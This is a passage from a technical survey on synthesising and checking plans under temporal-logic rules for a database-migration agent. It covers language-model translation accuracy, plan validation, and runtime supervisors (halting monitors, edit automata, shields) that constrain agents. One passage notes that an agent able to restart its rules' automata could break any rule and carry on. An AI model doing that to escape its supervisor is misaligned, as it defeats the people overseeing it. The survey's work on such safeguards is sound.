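All the versions have the same worst-case complexity as ordinary synthesis. Cao and colleagues tested them on 1,145 unrealisable specifications from the annual reactive synthesis competition, each a conjunction of 2 to 50 formulas. With five minutes per problem on a laptop, max-guarantee synthesis solved 1,060 and the variants of max-observation solved between 1,005 and 1,008. In 30 cases, time ran out before the program had built the automata. Max-observation found a higher value than max-guarantee on only 16 problems, so the simpler max-guarantee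 usually does as well on specifications like these. Max-observation synthesis was difficult when the the goal was to satisfy, for example, any 16 of 20 objectives, because there are 4,845 ways to choose them.

### Current solvers, and facts that the agent cannot see

Building the complete DFA before looking for a strategy wastes effort if the agent can win without visiting most of it. Several recent solvers therefore build the automaton and solve the game at the same time, stopping once they determine whether the agent can win from the initial state. One of these, ltlfsynt, was the top-ranked LTLf solver in the 2025 competition (Alon, Chakraborty et al., 2026, *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*). ltlfsynt stores the automaton's transitions as decision diagrams, a compressed format in which states share identical parts of their transition tables.

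Alon and colleagues extend this solver to problems in which the agent can't observe some of the environment's atoms. The agent has to choose its actions, and when to stop, so that the formula is true for every possible history of the hidden atoms. Suppose the administrator can't see whether a migration has corrupted the database, and that restore now works on an intact database too. The administrator can no longer use the earlier strategy, which restores only after a corruption, but can still make a backup, migrate and always restore, which leaves the database intact in either case.

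The standard method tracks a belief state, the set of all situations the agent might be in. After "backup, migrate", the administrator's belief state contains one situation with a migrated database and one with a corrupted database. Older tools build the whole belief-state automaton before solving the game. Alon and colleagues instead rewrite the formula after each step into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. They do this for every value of the hidden atoms and join the results with "and", so the program creates a belief state only when the search reaches it.

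A hidden atom can make a task longer without making it impossible. In one of their examples, the agent sees an input i and sets an output o, while another input u may be hidden. If u is true in the last step, o must have equalled i at some step. If u is false in the last step, i or o must have been true at some step. An agent that sees u can satisfy the condition that applies and stop after one step, but an agent that doesn't see u has to satisfy both. It can set o equal to i in the first step and, if i was false, set o to true in the second.

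With 90 seconds per problem, the new tool beat the better of two older tools on every family of problems. On three families designed for hidden information, it was between 28 and 127 times as fast. On four families of games and counters from the competition, in which Alon and colleagues hid a random half of the environment's atoms, it was between about 5 and almost 7,900 times as fast. They also ran a version that builds the whole belief-state automaton before it solves the game. The new tool was mostly between 1.2 and 5 times as fast as this version, and about 17 times as fast on a coin game. Most of the advantage over the older tools therefore comes from the better construction of belief states. The benchmarks are puzzles such as Nim, with simple rules and large state spaces, and they don't show how the tool would perform with a long list of operating procedures.

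### Tasks that never end

A strategy for an LTLf goal does not guarantee anything about what happens after it stops. That may be fine for a migration, but a backup service is supposed to run indefinitely, so its rules concern infinite traces. The logic LTLf+ expresses such rules by specifying which finite prefixes of the trace must satisfy an LTLf formula Φ.

| Formula | Beginnings that must satisfy Φ | Example |
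| --- | --- | --- |
| ∀Φ | all | no deletion ever follows an unverified migration |
| ∃Φ | at least one | the migration takes place |
| ∀∃Φ | infinitely many | backups never cease |
| ∃∀Φ | all from some point on | the new server eventually stays in service for good |

Authors can combine such formulas with "and", "or" and "not". The resulting logic is exactly as expressive as LTL on infinite traces. An administrator can use the form in the third row to require repeated backups, which G F backed-up failed to express in LTLf. If Φ is F(Last ∧ did-backup), then ∀∃Φ requires infinitely many moments at which a backup has just happened.

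*Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) studies obligations, the formulas that use only ∀ and ∃, which are much easier to solve than the full logic. Each part of the formula becomes a DFA, modified so that once it reaches an accepting state (for ∃Φ) or a rejecting state (for ∀Φ), it stays there. Once these DFAs are combined, a program can solve the game in time linear in the size of the resulting automaton, so the worst case is doubly exponential, as for LTLf.

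De Giacomo and colleagues count 25 of the 55 patterns in a widely used collection of specifications as obligations. The backup service's main requirement, that backups never cease, is not an obligation, and neither is the rule that a notice must follow every migration. If Φ is G(did-migrate → F did-notify), the formula ∀Φ would forbid all migrations, because the prefix ending at a migration contains no notice yet. The correct version is ∀∃Φ, which needs a solver for the full logic.

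De Giacomo and colleagues tested several algorithms for obligations on families of artificial formulas, allowing ten minutes per problem on a laptop. In a binary-counter benchmark, building the automata took most of the time, and all the algorithms performed almost identically. On the one family that allowed a direct comparison with an LTLf solver, their algorithms for infinite traces were faster and solved more problems, apparently because they handle the parts of the formula separately. The algorithm with the best theoretical running time did worst in most tests. It first has to divide the automaton into groups of mutually reachable states, and the tool stores automata in a form that makes this slow.

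## Checking the rules, the model and the plan before execution

Planning-time enforcement guarantees that a rule holds, provided that the formula expresses what its author meant, the model matches the world, the compiler and planner work correctly, and someone carries out the plan as written. The correctness theorems for compilers cover only part of the third condition. The fourth fails when an agent departs from the plan during execution. An administrator can test the first three before anything runs.

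### Testing a rule on traces

The easiest way to test a rule is to try it on a few short plans, some good and some bad. Here are five attempts to write the rule "back up before migrating", with wrong verdicts in bold.

| Rule as written | "backup, migrate" (should pass) | "migrate, backup" (should fail) | "migrate" (should fail) | "notify" (should pass) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `(sometime-before (migrated) (backed-up))` | pass | fail | fail | pass |
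| `(sometime-before (backed-up) (migrated))` | **fail** | **pass** | **pass** | pass |
| `(sometime-after (migrated) (backed-up))` | pass | **pass** | fail | pass |
| `(sometime (backed-up))` | pass | **pass** | fail | **fail** |
| ¬migrated U backed-up | pass | fail | fail | **fail** |

You can detect a rule that is too weak only by testing it on plans it should forbid, and one that is too strict only by testing it on plans it should allow. The mistake in the last row is easy to make. The prompt in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* tells language models to translate "visit the bathroom before the bedroom" into this form, so an agent that enters neither room breaks the rule. The English sentence may mean that, but a typical safety rule doesn't.

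A program can also find traces that distinguish two candidate formulas, φ and ψ. It builds an automaton for φ ∧ ¬ψ and looks for the shortest trace it accepts, then does the same for ψ ∧ ¬φ. For the "weak until" and "until" versions of the backup rule, the shortest such trace is the single state ∅, which is the trace of an empty plan. The rule's author then only has to judge a trace, and the people Greenman and colleagues surveyed were much better at that than at writing formulas.

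Two calls to a planner help to detect vacuous satisfaction. In the first, the rule's trigger is the only goal. If no action makes `deleted` true, the planner finds no plan, and a rule triggered by `deleted` can never apply. In the second, the planner must find a plan that reaches the ordinary goal and breaks the rule. If no such plan exists, the rule makes no difference to the task. With the automaton compilation of the backup rule, the second call requires the atom `broken` instead of forbidding it, and the planner returns "migrate, delete-old", an example of a plan the rule excludes.

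These checks find rules that have no effect, but they don't detect whether a rule has the intended meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates English into LTL. Of the system's outputs, 86.2 per cent were grammatical, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8 per cent had the intended meaning.

### Reading a formula back

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates a user's request into LTL. A program with fixed grammatical rules then turns the formula back into English, and the user must confirm that sentence before synthesis starts. A language model adds an explanation, but the user confirms only the sentence from the fixed rules. This seems wise, because a language model might hide a mistake that the user should notice. For the reversed backup rule, the sentence would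 be something like "whenever a backup exists, the database had already migrated", and few administrators would agree to that. How many errors users catch this way is unknown, since Bayat and colleagues leave that to future work.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) ask the language model to match each phrase of the requirement to a part of the formula. Their reviewers use a checklist that would also suit an administrator. They check whether the formula contains the right atoms, the right temporal operators with the right scope, and the right relation between condition and response.

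### How accurately language models translate rules

Bayat and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,475 LTL formulas, each with four English versions, and counted a model's translation of the English as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. Claude Opus 4.7 got 68 per cent right without examples and 69 per cent with them. GPT-5.5 got 63 and 67 per cent, and the weakest of the five language models got 45 and 47 per cent. Accuracy was lower for formulas with more operators, deeper nesting and larger automata, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less.

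These figures are probably worse than they would be for an administrator's rules, for two reasons. A program generated the formulas at random, so many are stranger than anything a person would ask for. Some of the English paraphrases were also faulty, and reviewers rewrote 29 per cent of them, which raised the average score by about ten points. However, when the sentences concerned a robot moving between coloured regions instead of abstract propositions, Claude Opus 4.7 got only 48 per cent right. Translation was the least reliable step in this pipeline. Among the correct translations that the control software could handle, the software found a controller for 97 per cent, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula.

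Results for PDDL vary even more. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) reports more than 92 per cent accuracy for all six language models tested. But the sentences were video game testers' goals, with no rules about the whole trace, and the prompt was carefully tuned to the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 25 to 34 per cent of translations into PDDL had the right meaning, and calls specification the bottleneck.

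*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* tests PDDL3 and LTL more directly. Language models had to write the whole planning problem, first without a constraint and then with a one-sentence constraint. A planner or automaton search then looked for a plan. The table gives the percentage of problems that ended in a correct plan in both cases.

| Language and method | Domain | Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
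| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDDL3, written in one go | BlocksWorld | 95 → 58 | 61 → 29 |
| PDDL3, constraint added by editing, errors revised | BlocksWorld | 100 → 74 | 61 → 39 |
| PDDL3, written in one go | CoinCollector | 93 → 48 | 54 → 21 |
| PDDL3, constraint added by editing, errors revised | CoinCollector | 92 → 59 | 60 → 32 |
| LTL, written in one go | CoinCollector | 97 → 36 | 100 → 44 |

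Language models made more syntax errors in PDDL3 than in older PDDL, perhaps because they see little PDDL3 in training. Revision in response to error messages removed many of these, and most of the remaining errors were in meaning, such as a missing or wrong constraints block. Some of the sentences changed the initial state or the goal, so the scores don't cover only rules about the trace. Scoring by plans could also credit a wrong formula that happens to lead to a correct plan. The researchers checked 20 samples by hand, found no such case and call the rate negligible, but finding none in 20 is compatible with a true rate above 10 per cent.

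A translated formula can be wrong in subtle ways. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a study of 112 aerospace requirements, describes one that said a navigation system in a certain mode must eventually produce an output. GPT-4o's formula required the output immediately. The same error would turn the administrator's G(migrated → F notified) into G(migrated → notified), and a good trace with the notice at the end would expose it. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) makes this kind of test possible by supplying example traces with each pair of sentence and formula. It notes that existing translation systems don't accept such traces as input.

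Another easy check is to translate the same requirement several times. Newcomb and Ochoa ran each of six language models five times on each of 15 requirements and measured consistency as the share of pairs of runs that agree. If four runs agree and one differs, the score is 6/10. A low score suggests that the requirement is ambiguous, but a high score is only weak evidence that the translation is correct, because all five runs may contain the same mistake. Their other measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With two correct formulas in five, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@3 is 0.9, but someone still has to identify the correct attempt.

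### Planning directly from rules in English

An administrator could skip the formula and give the English rules to a language model that writes the plan. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) tests this with PDDL3 constraints that a program translates into English. In one problem, three constraints, including one that a green door must stay locked, lengthen the shortest plan from 4 actions to 14. In Blocksworld, OpenAI's o3 found an optimal plan for 76 per cent of the problems with one constraint, 30 per cent with three, 26 per cent with five, 10 per cent with seven and none with ten. More constraints also mean longer plans, so the decline isn't due to the constraints alone. The invalid plans included impossible actions, relied on made-up facts or ignored constraints. A conventional planner had solved every problem in advance, because the benchmark compares the length of the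 model's plan with the optimal length.

*TCP* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2025) hides the constraints in a dialogue about a joint project and asks language models for the best schedule. Even the strongest models tested struggled. The scores on both benchmarks come from 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to newer ones.

### Where the model can be wrong

Suppose the administrator adds the rule that a backup must exist whenever the old copy is gone, `(always (imply (old-deleted) (backed-up)))`. The plan "backup, migrate, verify, delete-old" satisfies it. But the backup is on the old server, and the real deletion command wipes the whole machine. The domain file omits the effect of delete-old that makes backed-up false.

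| After | State in the model | State in the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| verify | {backed-up, migrated, verified} | {backed-up, migrated, verified} |
| delete-old | {backed-up, migrated, verified, old-deleted} | {migrated, verified, old-deleted} |

The last step breaks the rule when executed, but checking the plan against the domain file can't reveal this because the mistake is in the domain file. Once the missing effect is added, regressing the rule through delete-old gives "false", so the compiled action can never be applied and the problem has no solution. The administrator therefore needs an action that the model lacks, such as copying the backup to another machine.

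The administrator can test for missing effects by running the actions on a test system and comparing the predicted facts with the actual ones. The original domain has 92 combinations of a reachable state and an applicable action, so the administrator could try them all. In a larger domain, it may only be practical to rehearse the chosen plan, which for this plan takes four comparisons. Each comparison has to include the facts that the action supposedly leaves unchanged, since the error above concerns one of those. Listing what the plan relies on also helps. To satisfy the new rule, the plan relies on migrate, verify and delete-old all leaving the backup intact, and someone who knows the servers might question the assumption about delete-old without running anything.

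These tests matter more when a language model writes the domain. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, DeepSeek-R1's plain PDDL led to a correct plan for only 69 of 100 BlocksWorld problems, even without added constraints. The researchers could detect the failures because they had trusted domain files to replay the plans against. An administrator whose only domain file came from a language model has to compare that file with the real system.

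Other people and programs can also interfere with a plan. A nightly clean-up job might delete the backup between two steps, and no action in the model accounts for that. Watching the system while the administrator does nothing can expose such a job, because any change must have another cause. This may miss a job that runs once a month, so listing every person and program with permission to delete backups is a better test. The administrator can then suspend the job or add the loss of the backup as a possible outcome of each action. Adding that outcome makes the rule about always having a backup unrealisable together with the goal, because the backup may disappear just as the old copy does.

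A model can also be correct about every atom it contains but lack the atoms needed to distinguish a harmful situation from a harmless one. Suppose `verified` means that the new database has as many records as the old one. A copy with the right number of records but garbled text produces the same planning state as a good copy, so no formula can forbid deleting the original in one case and allow it in the other. To find such gaps, the administrator can describe a harmful and a harmless situation for each danger and look for an atom that differs between them. If there is none, the domain needs a new atom, such as `contents-match`, and an action that establishes it.

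### Validating the plan

A plan validator replays a finished plan, checking each precondition and the goal, and can also run an automaton for each rule. For the administrator's four-step plan, it checks four preconditions and one goal. If the validator accepts the plan, any undiscovered bugs in the planner's complicated search don't matter for this plan's safety.

It matters which problem the validator reads. If it replays the plan on the original problem and checks the original rules, the safety guarantee no longer depends on the compiler being correct either. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* uses the validator VAL to replay plans on its own trusted problem files instead of those the language models wrote. In *LexiCon*, Mantenoglou and colleagues validate plans on the compiled problem and rely on the theorem that such plans also satisfy the original problem. That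 is reasonable for a benchmark, but if a bug in the compiler dropped the backup precondition, this validator would accept "migrate, delete-old". Their program also replaces any action that doesn't follow the required format with the most similar action in the domain. A safety check shouldn't do this, because the plan it approves may differ from the plan that is executed.

The validator could be wrong. An administrator should at least test it on each rule with a plan that breaks that rule, since some tools may read a constraints block and ignore it. A formally verified validator gives stronger assurance, because a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs) has confirmed that its algorithm accepts only plans that satisfy a written definition of validity. People then have to trust that definition, the proof assistant and the software that reads the files, but not the validator's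 algorithm. The administrator should also check that the proof covers rules about the trace, not just preconditions and goals.

To validate a strategy, the validator has to follow every possible outcome of each action. It can do this using the round numbers from the computation of the winning region. For example, the strategy "back up, migrate, and restore if the database is corrupted" starts in a state numbered 3. Backup leads to a state numbered 2, migrate leads to 0 or 1, and restore leads from 1 to 0. Regardless of how the solver found these numbers, the validator only has to check that each action is applicable, that every possible outcome has a lower number than the state before it, and that the states numbered 0 satisfy the goal.

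### When no plan comes back

If a planner runs out of time or memory, a plan may still exist. Some planners also skip actions that look unpromising, so they can finish searching and still miss a plan. A limit on plan length can also rule out valid plans. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, for example, the prompt told language models to allow 100 steps when they wrote code for a constraint solver, so a negative answer from the solver proves only that no plan fits within 100 steps.

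Such an answer becomes a proof if the limit is high enough. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so if N states are reachable, it has at most N − 1 actions. The administrator's problem with the compiled backup rule has 12 reachable states, so a complete search up to 11 actions is enough to determine whether a plan exists. With 50 atoms, however, the required limit could exceed a quadrillion actions.

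A certificate of unsolvability lets a separate program check the planner's negative answer. One kind is a set of states C with three properties:

- The initial state is in C.
- No applicable action leads from a state in C to a state outside it.
- No state in C satisfies the goal.

By induction, every plan stays in C and so never reaches the goal. In the corrected model, where deleting the old copy destroys the backup, C can be the set of states in which old-deleted is false. The initial state is in C. Only delete-old could lead out of C, and its precondition is false after compilation. No state in C satisfies the goal, because the goal requires old-deleted.

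A program can check the second property by regression, without listing the states. If C also stands for the formula that describes the set, then for every action a,

C ∧ precondition of a → R(C, a)

must be true in every state. Certificates aren't always this short. Planning is PSPACE-complete, and if every unsolvable problem had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, NP and PSPACE would be the same class, which most computer scientists doubt.

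A validator can check a plan against the original rules, but a certificate for the compiled problem proves only that the compiled problem has no solution. For example, a compiler that followed the mistaken description of `sometime-before` in the LiftedTCORE paper by Mantenoglou and colleagues would block every migration, and a valid certificate would confirm that the compiled problem has no plan. To avoid relying on the compiler, the certificate has to describe pairs of original states and automaton states.

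### Finding the rules that conflict

Suppose the administrator's original model has to satisfy four rules:

- backup: `(sometime-before (migrated) (backed-up))`
- verification: `(sometime-before (old-deleted) (verified))`
- early notice: `(sometime-before (migrated) (notified))`
- checked notice: `(sometime-before (notified) (verified))`

Users want notice before a migration, and the operations team wants no notice sent until somebody has verified the new copy. The planner proves that no plan exists. To find out why, the administrator removes the rules one at a time, putting a rule back only if removing it makes the problem solvable.

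| Rules in force | Result | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all four | no plan | start removing rules |
| verification, early notice, checked notice | no plan | leave out backup |
| early notice, checked notice | no plan | leave out verification |
| checked notice | "migrate, delete-old" | put early notice back |
| early notice | "notify, migrate, delete-old" | put checked notice back |

The two notice rules remain. This procedure works because removing a rule never removes a valid plan, so a rule that the administrator had to put back stays necessary for the conflict as other rules are removed. If the planner times out on a test, the administrator should put the rule back. The remaining rules will still conflict, though some may not be needed for the conflict.

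The procedure finds a minimal conflict, a set of rules that no longer conflict if any one of them is removed, but not always the smallest such set. To find the smallest, the administrator can test each rule on its own, then every pair, and so on. With 20 rules, checking just the single rules and pairs takes up to 210 tests. There may also be several separate conflicts, so the administrator has to run the planner again after relaxing a rule.

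Another approach turns the rules into preferences of equal weight and asks an optimal planner to break as few as possible. This identifies a rule to give up but doesn't explain what that rule conflicts with. Rules that nobody would give up, like the backup rule, must remain hard constraints.

The two notice rules conflict only because the model requires a migrated database for verify. The rules alone allow a trace with verification first, then the notice, then the migration, so comparing them doesn't reveal the conflict. The administrator should therefore recheck the good and bad traces and the model before relaxing either rule. Here the fault is that the atom `notified` stands for both an announcement before the migration and a confirmation after it. With separate atoms, `announced` and `confirmed`, the plan "backup, announce, migrate, verify, confirm, delete-old" satisfies all four rules,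 so none has to be relaxed.

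## What runtime supervision can enforce, and what only planning ahead can

A plan that passes every check can still go wrong if the agent departs from it or the servers don't behave as the model predicts. A supervisor that watches execution can catch some of these failures. Which ones it can catch depends on whether it can only refuse actions or also perform them, and on whether it has a model of the actions or only the rule.

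### Supervisors that can only halt

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that follow a program's steps and terminate the program just before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system access controls work this way. Schneider describes such a monitor as a security automaton. If the automaton has a transition for the program's next step, the step goes ahead; otherwise, the program stops. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has one state for "no file read yet" and one for "file read", and the second has no transition for sending.

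Schneider proves that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "nothing bad ever happens". A monitor can't predict what the program will do next, and the program might stop at any moment. The monitor therefore has to prevent any partial run that breaks the rule, even if the next step would have satisfied it. So a halting monitor can enforce a rule only if every beginning of a permitted run is itself permitted, and every forbidden run breaks the rule after finitely many steps.

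The backup rule meets both conditions. It resembles history-based access control, which Basin (2012) gives as a typical policy that monitors can enforce. The rule "every migration must be followed by a notice" doesn't meet the conditions, because "migrate, notify" is permitted but its beginning, "migrate", is not. A halting monitor can forbid all migrations, or it can allow them and risk that the agent stops before sending the notice. In a similar example from Schneider, once a customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the seller does except providing the service, but it can't make the seller act.

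The monitor also can't enforce some safety properties because they depend on things it can't control. Suppose users must never go more than ten minutes without news after a migration. The monitor can halt the agent, but that doesn't stop the ten minutes from running out. If the limit is ten commands instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the agent before the eleventh, though users still get no news.

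The result also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. For the fresh-check rule, the monitor has to recognise every way of deleting the old copy, including a general shell command or a script that deletes it as a side effect.

### Supervisors that can change the sequence

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. These monitors must be sound, meaning that the sequence of actions that actually happens always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that a sequence that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning.

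If the agent tries to migrate without a backup, an edit automaton can insert the backup and then let the migration through. It can also enforce the notice rule by holding back `migrate` until the agent attempts `notify`, then releasing both in order. This leaves both actions unchanged when the agent follows the rule and prevents the migration if the agent never sends the notice.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every reasonable safety property, some liveness properties (rules that any unfinished run could still satisfy) and some properties that are neither. The only computable safety property that no monitor can enforce is the one that forbids everything, including doing nothing.

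Holding actions back is harder with databases than in theory. If the automaton delays `migrate` until the notice goes out, there is no copy to verify before then, and the agent has to tell users about the migration before it knows whether it worked. Inserting actions is safer when the right action is obvious and likely to succeed. When several actions are missing and their order matters, the monitor has to plan, which requires a model of the actions.

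### Four verdicts on an unfinished trace

A monitor can also just report a rule's status. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts for LTLf rules, based on the trace so far and all its possible finite continuations.

| Verdict | Trace so far | Continuations | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
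| permanently satisfied | satisfies the rule | all satisfy it | "notified at some point", after the notice |
| currently satisfied | satisfies the rule | at least one violates it | the backup rule, before any backup or migration |
| currently violated | violates the rule | at least one satisfies it | "notified at some point", before the notice |
| permanently violated | violates the rule | none satisfies it | the backup rule, after a migration without a backup |

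A program can label each state of a DFA with one of these verdicts in advance. An accepting state means permanent satisfaction if only accepting states are reachable from it, and current satisfaction otherwise. A non-accepting state means permanent violation if no accepting state is reachable from it, and current violation otherwise. For LDLf, *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) proves that the automata for the four verdicts differ only in which states accept, so a single automaton with labelled states is enough. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) points out that monitoring can stop after a permanent verdict, and that any verdict becomes final when the execution ends.

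The verdicts also give a simple test of whether a monitor can enforce a rule by halting. Winkler and colleagues observe that a safety property is never "currently violated", because any violation of it is permanent. If a rule's automaton can reach a "currently violated" state, satisfying the rule from that state takes a further action, which halting can't supply.

### A migration that breaks no rule

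In the uncertain version of the administrator's problem, a migration may corrupt the database, and restoring it requires a backup. The objective is to end with the migration attempted and the database not corrupted. The table compares three ways of judging a situation. The first uses only the formula. The second also uses the model, which limits the possible continuations to those the actions can produce. The third depends on whether some strategy can guarantee the objective whatever the outcomes.

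| State reached | Formula only | Formula and model | Guarantee still possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ∅ | currently violated | currently violated | yes |
| {backed-up} | currently violated | currently violated | yes |
| {attempted, migrated} | currently satisfied | permanently satisfied | yes |
| {attempted, corrupted, backed-up} | currently violated | currently violated | yes |
| {attempted, corrupted} | currently violated | permanently violated | no |

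At the start, "currently violated" only means that the task isn't finished. The formula depends only on the last state, so a monitor without a model never gives a permanent verdict. If it blocks only permanent violations, it blocks nothing, so it lets the agent migrate without a backup. After the corruption, it still reports that the objective could come true. This is correct by the definition of the verdicts, because the trace ∅, {attempted, corrupted}, {attempted} satisfies the formula, even though no action in this domain leads to its last state.

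A monitor with the model detects that the objective can no longer be achieved as soon as the database is corrupted, which is one step too late. Before the migration, it can report only that the objective is achievable, because the migration might succeed. A program can rule out the migration in advance only if it treats the outcome as an opponent's choice, as the winning-region computation does.

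### Shields

A shield applies this analysis at runtime, using a winning region computed beforehand. It permits an action only if all the action's modelled outcomes lie in that region. In the administrator's problem, it blocks only `migrate` in state ∅. The agent is otherwise free to choose, so it can make a second backup or retry the migration after a restore.

The administrator could have achieved the same result with the rule "back up before migrating" and a halting monitor that has no model. The analysis derives this rule from the objective and the actions, so nobody has to think of it. That matters little here, but in a domain with many unreliable actions, a person could easily overlook a step that leads to a dead end.

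A shield can also stop the agent from making backups forever, by limiting the number of actions and using the round numbers from the winning-region computation. It permits an action only if every outcome's round number is at most the number of actions left after it. With a limit of five, the agent can make three backups but not a fourth, because it needs two actions to migrate and possibly restore. If the agent then does nothing, the shield has to carry out the migration itself, so it must be able to insert actions.

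The shield and a strategy computed before execution depend on the same model for their guarantees. If the model doesn't list corruption as a possible outcome, the shield permits the migration without a backup. But a shield that inspects the servers can avoid mistakes about the current state. For example, if the backup file is empty, the shield still treats the state as ∅ and keeps blocking the migration.

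### What supervision can do without a model

The fresh-check rule is the strongest case for supervision. Its automaton has three states and reads only the names of the commands `migrate`, `verify` and `delete-old`. The supervisor needs no domain file, so effects or outcomes missing from one can't cause it to make mistakes. It blocks deletion of the old copy after an unverified migration even if the agent abandons its plan or never had one. If the supervisor can intercept every deletion, planning ahead makes the agent more likely to finish the task but adds no safety for this rule.

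Supervision also covers unforeseen events. Suppose another team migrates the database again after the agent has verified the copy. The next step in the agent's plan is to delete the original, and nothing in the plan shows that the check is out of date. A supervisor that receives both teams' commands will block the deletion.

Many systems don't come with a model. Winkler and colleagues recommend monitoring for systems whose internal workings are inaccessible or too complex to formalise, including AI agents. Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Schneider explains that runtime enforcement is unnecessary when an analysis has proved that a program can't break the rule. Such a proof is rarely available for an agent that may issue any command.

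A supervisor follows only the actual trace, so the number of possible planning states doesn't affect it. Its main computational burden is the automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the rule. The supervisor can instead use progression, TLPLAN's method of rewriting the rule after each state, and then check whether any continuation could satisfy or violate what remains.

Winkler and colleagues compared monitoring with automata and monitoring by progression on 3,637 combinations of a business-process rule and a recorded trace, with a three-minute limit for each. Automata succeeded on 2,621 combinations and progression on 3,535, while running both in parallel succeeded on 3,577. When the automaton was small enough to build, monitoring with it was usually faster than progression. The median time was 0.01 seconds with the better automaton tool and 0.19 seconds with progression.

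Arithmetic makes monitoring harder. Suppose a number x must increase at every step and must equal 2 at some point. After the values 0 and 3, the rule is permanently violated. An automaton that treats "x increases" and "x equals 2" as unrelated atoms still classes the rule as one that a later state could satisfy. No algorithm can find the right verdict in every case when rules include arithmetic. On 36 problems with arithmetic, progression succeeded on 32, and an automaton method extended to handle numbers succeeded on 19.

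### Checking whether the rest of the plan still works

A supervisor that has the plan can use regression to decide whether an unexpected change matters. It works backwards from the goal through the actions, calculating what must be true before each one for the rest of the plan to succeed. Here are the conditions for the plan "backup, migrate, verify, delete-old", with the backup rule and `(always (imply (old-deleted) (verified)))` compiled into the actions.

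| Next action | What must be true now |
| --- | --- |
| backup | the old copy exists |
| migrate | the old copy exists, and a backup has existed at some time |
| verify | the database has migrated |
| delete-old | the database has migrated, and the new copy is verified |

Suppose somebody deletes the backup after the migration. Neither remaining condition mentions the backup, so the agent can continue. A supervisor that compared the actual state with the predicted one would stop the plan, even though both rules still hold. If another team's migration makes `verified` false just before the plan's deletion step, the last condition fails and the supervisor stops the plan.

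These conditions can miss a violation that an outside event causes directly. If the old server burns down after the migration, the original is gone and the new copy is unverified, which violates the second rule, but the condition for `verify` still holds. The compiler left out a check for this because none of the modelled actions could cause such a violation at that point. The administrator should therefore monitor the rules as well as the plan.

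The method takes little computation during execution, since the supervisor evaluates one prepared formula before each action. But it relies on the model's description of what the remaining actions do. If the model omits that `delete-old` also wipes the backup, the supervisor can't detect this until the backup is gone.

### Replanning under the original rules

When the rest of the plan no longer works, the agent can ask for a new one. The planner must then account for both the current facts and the status of each rule after the steps already taken. If it uses only the current facts, it can treat a rule as broken when it isn't, as an earlier example showed, or omit an obligation that still has to be met.

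Suppose the agent makes a backup, migrates and crashes before it verifies the copy. The planner receives the current state {backed-up, migrated}, the original goal and the fresh-check rule. If the planner restarts the rule's automaton, the automaton begins in the state `checked`, since the new trace contains no migration. The shortest plan is then "delete-old", which deletes the original while the only other live copy is unverified. If the planner starts from the automaton's saved state, `unchecked`, it returns "verify, delete-old".

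With a compiled problem, the administrator can do this by keeping the compiled actions and copying the current values of the monitoring atoms into the new initial state. Running the compiler again from the current facts would lose those values. If the crash may have erased the agent's records, the supervisor has to keep its own copy.

Replanning also comes too late when an outcome leads to a dead end. In the uncertain migration, a planner that assumes every action will succeed returns the plan "migrate". If the database gets corrupted, the planner searches again and finds no plan. A program that considers both outcomes beforehand would have started with a backup.

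If an outside event has permanently broken a hard rule, every later attempt to plan under that rule fails. The administrator can stop the work or restart the rule's automaton so that the rule applies only from then on. A person should make that decision, because an agent that could restart automata could break any rule and then restart its automaton to continue planning.

### Adding a goal during execution

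Sometimes the plan is fine but the task changes. In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026) study an agent that receives a new LTLf goal while carrying out a strategy. The new strategy must achieve the original goal on the whole trace, including the steps already taken, and the new goal on the trace from the current step onward.

Suppose the administrator has migrated the database and then learns that users must receive a notice before the old copy is deleted. The program keeps the automaton for the original rules in its current state and builds another for the new rule, ¬old-deleted W notified, which starts in its initial state. It then combines the two automata and computes the winning region. If the present situation lies in that region, the program returns a strategy. Otherwise, it reports that no strategy can guarantee both the original rules and the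 new one.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that switching to the new strategy preserves the guarantee for the original goal. In the worst case, solving the problem takes doubly exponential time in the length of the goals, as ordinary synthesis does, but polynomial time in the length of the history. They also consider rewriting the original goal by progression and restarting synthesis. The rewritten formula can be exponentially longer, though its smallest automaton is never larger than the original goal's.

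For safety rules, their algorithm is a better guide than their definition, as is also true of Cao and colleagues' method. The definition lets a rule count as satisfied after the first state, while the algorithm requires all the goals to hold at the same moment.

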